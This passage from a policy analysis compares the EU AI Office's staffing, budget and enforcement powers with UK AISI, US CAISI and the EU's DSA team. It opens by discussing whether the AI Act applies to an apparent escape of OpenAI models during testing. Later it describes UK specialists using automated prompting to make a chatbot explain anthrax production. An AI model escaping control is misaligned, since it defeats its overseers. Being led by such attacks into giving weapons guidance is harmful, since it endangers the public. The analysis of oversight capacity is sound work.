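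A second legal obstacle remained after August. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers that place GPAI models on the EU market. The Act generally exempts research and testing before release, and OpenAI's models caused the harm during testing. Bot Mutiny and Constantin both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

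In the Commission's favour, a provider's duties can begin before release, because the provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. The testing exemption would also be a weaker defence if OpenAI already offered either model in the EU. The office could perhaps focus on OpenAI's general security practices, which fall under its duties for released models, instead of treating the escape itself as the breach.

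The delay between July and December therefore seems to have had at least partly legal causes. Staffing could still have contributed, because the office needed technical specialists to judge the companies' documents and lawyers to find a sound basis for a case. But it would take a court ruling or a change in the law, not more staff, to settle whether the Act covers tests of unreleased models.

### How many people the office needs

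One of the two prominent outside estimates comes from Voss, who in December 2024 called for more than 200 people in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units by the end of 2025. He argued that the office needed expertise in every systemic risk, in market developments and in the law, and had to keep pace with the technology. His number seems to come mainly from a comparison with the Commission's platform-enforcement team, for which Virkkunen had promised 200 people. It is therefore a reasonable political benchmark, but not a calculation of how many people each task would take.

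The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for GPAI supervision by 2030. According to Christoph, it concluded that the planned staff and budget appeared inadequate for the office's future enforcement work. The two enforcement units had 72 people in July 2026, but the recommendation is for 2030.

Reaching 160 would require 88 more people, or about 20 to 26 a year, depending on whether the deadline is the end or the beginning of 2030. Between December 2024 and July 2026, the units seem to have grown by about 26 people a year. The target is achievable if that growth continues, but hiring across the office had slowed by mid-2026.

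The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gave a more positive account. It described "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers in reserve for when dialogue is not sufficient. It also stated that the office had established the structures and skills it needed to use those powers. If most providers cooperate, this approach would require fewer lawyers than a series of formal cases, but it would not save much technical work, since staff would still have to understand and challenge what the companies say. The Commission is assessing its own preparations and gives no staff numbers to support its conclusion.

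SaferAI's Touzet accepted that resources were limited and recommended concentrating them on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control just because there had been no visible incident. The August requests partly followed this approach, with detailed security questions for only a selected group.

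The Commission has not published a count of providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, so this simple estimate of the workload assumes eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X. Soares names these companies when discussing who signed the Code of Practice, but some may not have a model in this category, and other companies may have one.

| Staffing assumption | People | Providers | People per provider |
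| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety unit, July 2026 | 38 | 8 | 4.8 |
| AI Safety unit, focusing on four providers | 38 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Both enforcement units, July 2026 | 72 | 8 | 9 |
| Pour Demain's recommendation for 2030 | 160 | 8 | 20 |
| Voss's recommendation for 2025 | 200 | 8 | 25 |

If there were 12 providers instead of eight, the AI Safety unit would have about three people for each. Using Virkkunen's figure of "over 40" staff instead of 38 changes this ratio little.

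Nearly five people per provider may be enough to hold regular dialogues and read documents. But the Commission lists five broad types of systemic risk, so the unit has about one person per risk per provider, including managers and support staff. A specialist in biological risks, for example, would presumably cover several companies. If the office evaluated one company's model in depth for all five risks, it would probably have to take specialists away from supervising other companies or bring in outside experts.

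## Comparison with the UK and US institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test the most capable AI models, but they do not regulate the companies that make them. The UK government launched AISI in November 2023. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government science agency. It also began in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the US commerce secretary gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI.

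Some of this work resembles what the AI Office's AI Safety unit would do in a formal evaluation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, describes four UK specialists trying to make a chatbot explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute reports such weaknesses to the company, which can then improve its safeguards.

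### Staff and budgets

UK AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models, according to the annual report for the year to March 2026 by DSIT (2026), the UK's science department. The latest total for the whole institute is from August 2025, when it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical. The Star's article gives "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that probably counts only technical staff. Otherwise the institute would have lost more than half its staff in nine months, while DSIT was reporting growth.

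The institute's yearly budget is harder to establish. The Star reports £360 million in government backing, which is a total rather than an annual amount. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October but did not say how many years it would cover. The institute's initial £100 million was also a lump sum.

CAISI has much less money than the UK institute. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the lawmakers' letter in ARI's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund to spread over two years. Even if the UK's £360 million had to last ten years, it would provide about $48 million a year, roughly three times IFP's estimate for CAISI.

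The Trump administration wants to expand CAISI. NIST (2026) requested an increase in CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, while IFP gives the request as $27 million. The same plan would cut overall funding for NIST's laboratories by 14%. The House of Representatives' version of the budget would give the laboratories close to the requested amount, but NIST's June presentation does not show how much of that would go to CAISI.

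Neither NIST's presentation nor IFP's analysis gives CAISI's headcount, but IFP's cost assumptions allow a rough estimate. It assumes $350,000 per employee, including costs beyond salary, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% of the result for contracts and computing:

$15 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) ÷ $350,000 ≈ 33 people

This is the number of people the 2026 budget could support at IFP's rates, not the actual headcount. The $28 million request would support about 62 people.

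In October 2026, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) converted the new £120 million for UK AISI to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound. Transformer's September 2025 rate of about $1.18 to the euro puts the AI Office's estimated pay bill of €15–27 million at about $18–32 million. The euro rate is a year older, so small differences between the dollar amounts mean little.

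| | AI Office | AI Safety unit | UK AISI | US CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | 38 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | About 33 (estimate from 2026 budget) |
| Technical staff | No separate count (July 2026) | A majority (June 2026) | Over 100 (March 2026) | No separate count (June 2026) |
| Annual budget | No separate budget; pay about €15–27 million (2026 estimate) | No separate budget (2026) | No yearly figure; £360 million in total (May 2026) and £120 million more (October 2026) | About $15 million (fiscal 2026); $28 million requested (fiscal 2027) |
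| Legal powers | Can demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines (since August 2026) | Carries out technical work for the office's powers (since August 2026) | Cannot compel access to models (November 2026) | Tests companies' private models by agreement (2026) |
| Main work | Enforcement, guidance, research funding and AI adoption (2026) | Evaluating models and systemic risks (2026) | Testing models and safety research (2026) | Testing, standards, secure deployment and tracking competition with China (2026) |
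| Sources | Soares | Soares, Pisonero Hernández | DSIT, Transformer, The Star | NIST, IFP |

### Which figures to compare

The AI Office has 145 staff and UK AISI has 250, but the gap is larger for model testing because most of the office's staff do other work. UK AISI doesn't have to write guidance on the AI Act, prepare fines or defend them in court.

The AI Safety unit is a better match for the institute's technical staff. The UK has over 100 technical specialists, while the unit has at most 38, since some of its staff are not technical. But not all of the UK specialists test models. The AI Security Institute also lists research into safeguards, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and control, which the AI Office can leave to others. The EU's contractors also reduce the difference, though their number is not public.

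The UK institute published its safety findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. The AI Office, which could not demand an evaluation before August 2026, has had much less practice evaluating models.

The EU compares better with CAISI. CAISI's 2026 budget would support about as many people as the AI Safety unit employs, and CAISI's staff also have to work on standards and analyse foreign models. IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it, and $26 million for a minimal version. IFP based these estimates partly on a comparison with UK AISI, so they aren't independent evidence of how large a testing body should be.

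The EU needs less money than the US for a team of the same size, provided that it can recruit suitable people at its rates. The Commission's average cost for a contract agent in 2025 was €126,839 (about $150,000), including buildings and IT, while IFP puts the cost of a CAISI employee at $350,000.

### Pay, nationality and recruitment

The AI Office advertises pay of up to about $120,000, while The Star reports that UK AISI staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000). The gap in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff pay little tax, while British income tax and national insurance would take more than a third of a £145,000 salary. At the top of each range, a specialist in London might not take home much more than one in Brussels.

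UK AISI can pay more than most of the civil service because it adds a "technical talent allowance" to base salaries. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, it also contributes 28.97% of base salary to employees' pensions. The leading AI companies still offer more, and their technical staff can earn millions of dollars a year. Many of the institute's staff gave up such pay, so salary alone probably doesn't explain why it has hired faster than the AI Office.

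Nationality may matter more. AI Office staff must be EU citizens, and Transformer also describes an informal wish for balance among the 27 member states. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, the American who heads its red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, could not have joined the AI Office's staff unless he was also an EU citizen.

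The UK also restricts whom it can hire. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Some jobs require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. These rules affect fewer of the researchers whom both institutions want than the AI Office's rules do.

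EU recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. UK AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews. This may not be quick either, but the institute tailors the process to the job. In 2024 it also approached the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, about hiring specialists. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) called these specialists "some of the most heavily recruited individuals in their fields".

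UK AISI has had turnover in its leadership despite better conditions. It had an interim director in May 2026 and later advertised the permanent post at £100,000 to £162,500, according to its *Director AISI* notice. Its careers page describes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal as former research leaders. The new British government also decided in 2026 to break up the institute's parent department. Computer Weekly reported a warning in the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months.

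The available evidence on CAISI concerns its parent agency, NIST, which had lost about 420 employees by May 2025 through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff. NIST did not say how many of them worked on AI safety. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff and argues that senior researchers would need to be paid more than the normal federal maximum. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

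### The Digital Services Act team

A closer comparison for the AI Office's legal work is the team in the same Commission department that enforces the DSA against the largest online platforms and search engines. Steger and Khan (2025), in *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, asked the Commission how many people it had hired for this work. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, replied that the Commission aimed to have 202 full-time equivalents on the DSA team by the end of 2025.

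The European Commission recruited 80 people for DSA work in 2025, of whom 54 joined the department in Brussels and 26 went to the Commission's offices in member states, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The AI Office's two enforcement units employed fewer than 80 people in total in July 2026.

Tasks funded by platform fees took about 138 full-time equivalents: 34 officials and temporary agents, 92 contract agents and 12 seconded national experts. This total excludes other DSA work and counts people only from the date they joined, so it isn't a headcount and doesn't show that the Commission missed its target of 202. If 150 people were already working on the DSA in January 2025, as Steger and Khan wrote, 80 recruits would have been enough to reach the target even after some departures.

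During 2025 the DSA team sent more than 80 information requests, issued preliminary findings in seven cases and accepted binding commitments from one company. It also imposed its first fine, €120 million on X, more than two years after the first obligations for large platforms took effect. The AI Office's two enforcement units have about half of the DSA team's 138 full-time equivalents, so matching its pace would be difficult.

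### What the AI Office could borrow

The DSA team's main advantage is that the platforms pay for it. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of supervision and charges the companies in advance. It collected €54.8 million in 2025 for work in 2026, and every company paid on time. The law reserves this money for supervision, whereas the AI Office shares Digital Europe funding with projects that promote AI.

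A similar fee could cover a larger AI Office. The 160 supervisory staff that Pour Demain recommended would cost about €20.3 million a year at the DSA team's average rate for contract agents. If the eight companies in the earlier workload estimate split this equally, each would pay about €2.5 million a year.

The DSA's formula would divide the cost less evenly. Euronews (2025) reported that the DSA limits each platform's fee to 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit. Under the same limit, an AI company would need about €5 billion in annual profit before it could be charged €2.5 million, and one that made a loss would pay nothing. Large, profitable companies would probably pay most of the bill, unless legislators based the fee on turnover instead.

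The DSA fee also depends on the number of users, which may be even harder to count for AI models because other companies build them into their products. TikTok objected to the use of outside estimates of its user numbers, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the first fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) reported. Those judgments are under appeal, and in March 2026 the Commission counted eleven ongoing court cases about its fees.

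The EU would have to amend the AI Act to introduce a fee, and the Commission had no plans for a similar fee even under its other main law on large platforms. More money also wouldn't remove hiring delays. The DSA team spent €8.1 million less on staff in 2025 than the Commission had forecast, a shortfall of over a quarter, because people joined later than expected. It had the same problem in 2024, according to Euronews (2025).

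The AI Office could adopt some of the DSA team's practices without a new fee. In 2025 the DSA team spent €21.4 million on outside support, IT and other operating costs, slightly more than it spent on its own staff. This included €5 million for expertise from the EU's intellectual property agency. A similar agreement might help the AI Office examine whether model providers comply with copyright rules. The Commission could also publish the AI Office's staff by category and its actual spending each year, as it does for the DSA team.

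### Whether legal powers can replace staff

Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". However, the office may need fewer specialists than UK AISI because it can require companies to do part of the work and can appoint members of its Scientific Panel as evaluators.

The UK's experience shows why those powers are valuable. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days, but the institute had no legal power to require it. UK AISI's researchers also don't receive information about how companies train their leading models, which the AI Office can demand.

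The AI Office can also use some of the UK institute's work. Several other national institutes already use Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running model evaluations. Lloyd (2026) told the House of Lords in *Artificial Intelligence* that UK AISI also coordinates an international network on AI evaluation, of which the EU is a member. But the institute shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies. Even if the AI Office received a confidential result, it would probably have to repeat the test before using the result against a company that could challenge the evidence.

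Powers therefore help much more with getting documents and access than with interpreting what the documents contain. The DSA team also has strong powers and pays for outside expertise, yet the Commission still decided that it needed about 200 people. The AI Office may not need as many, because platforms raise a wider range of issues than AI models, from illegal products to the protection of children. But the Commission has not explained why about a third of that number should be enough.
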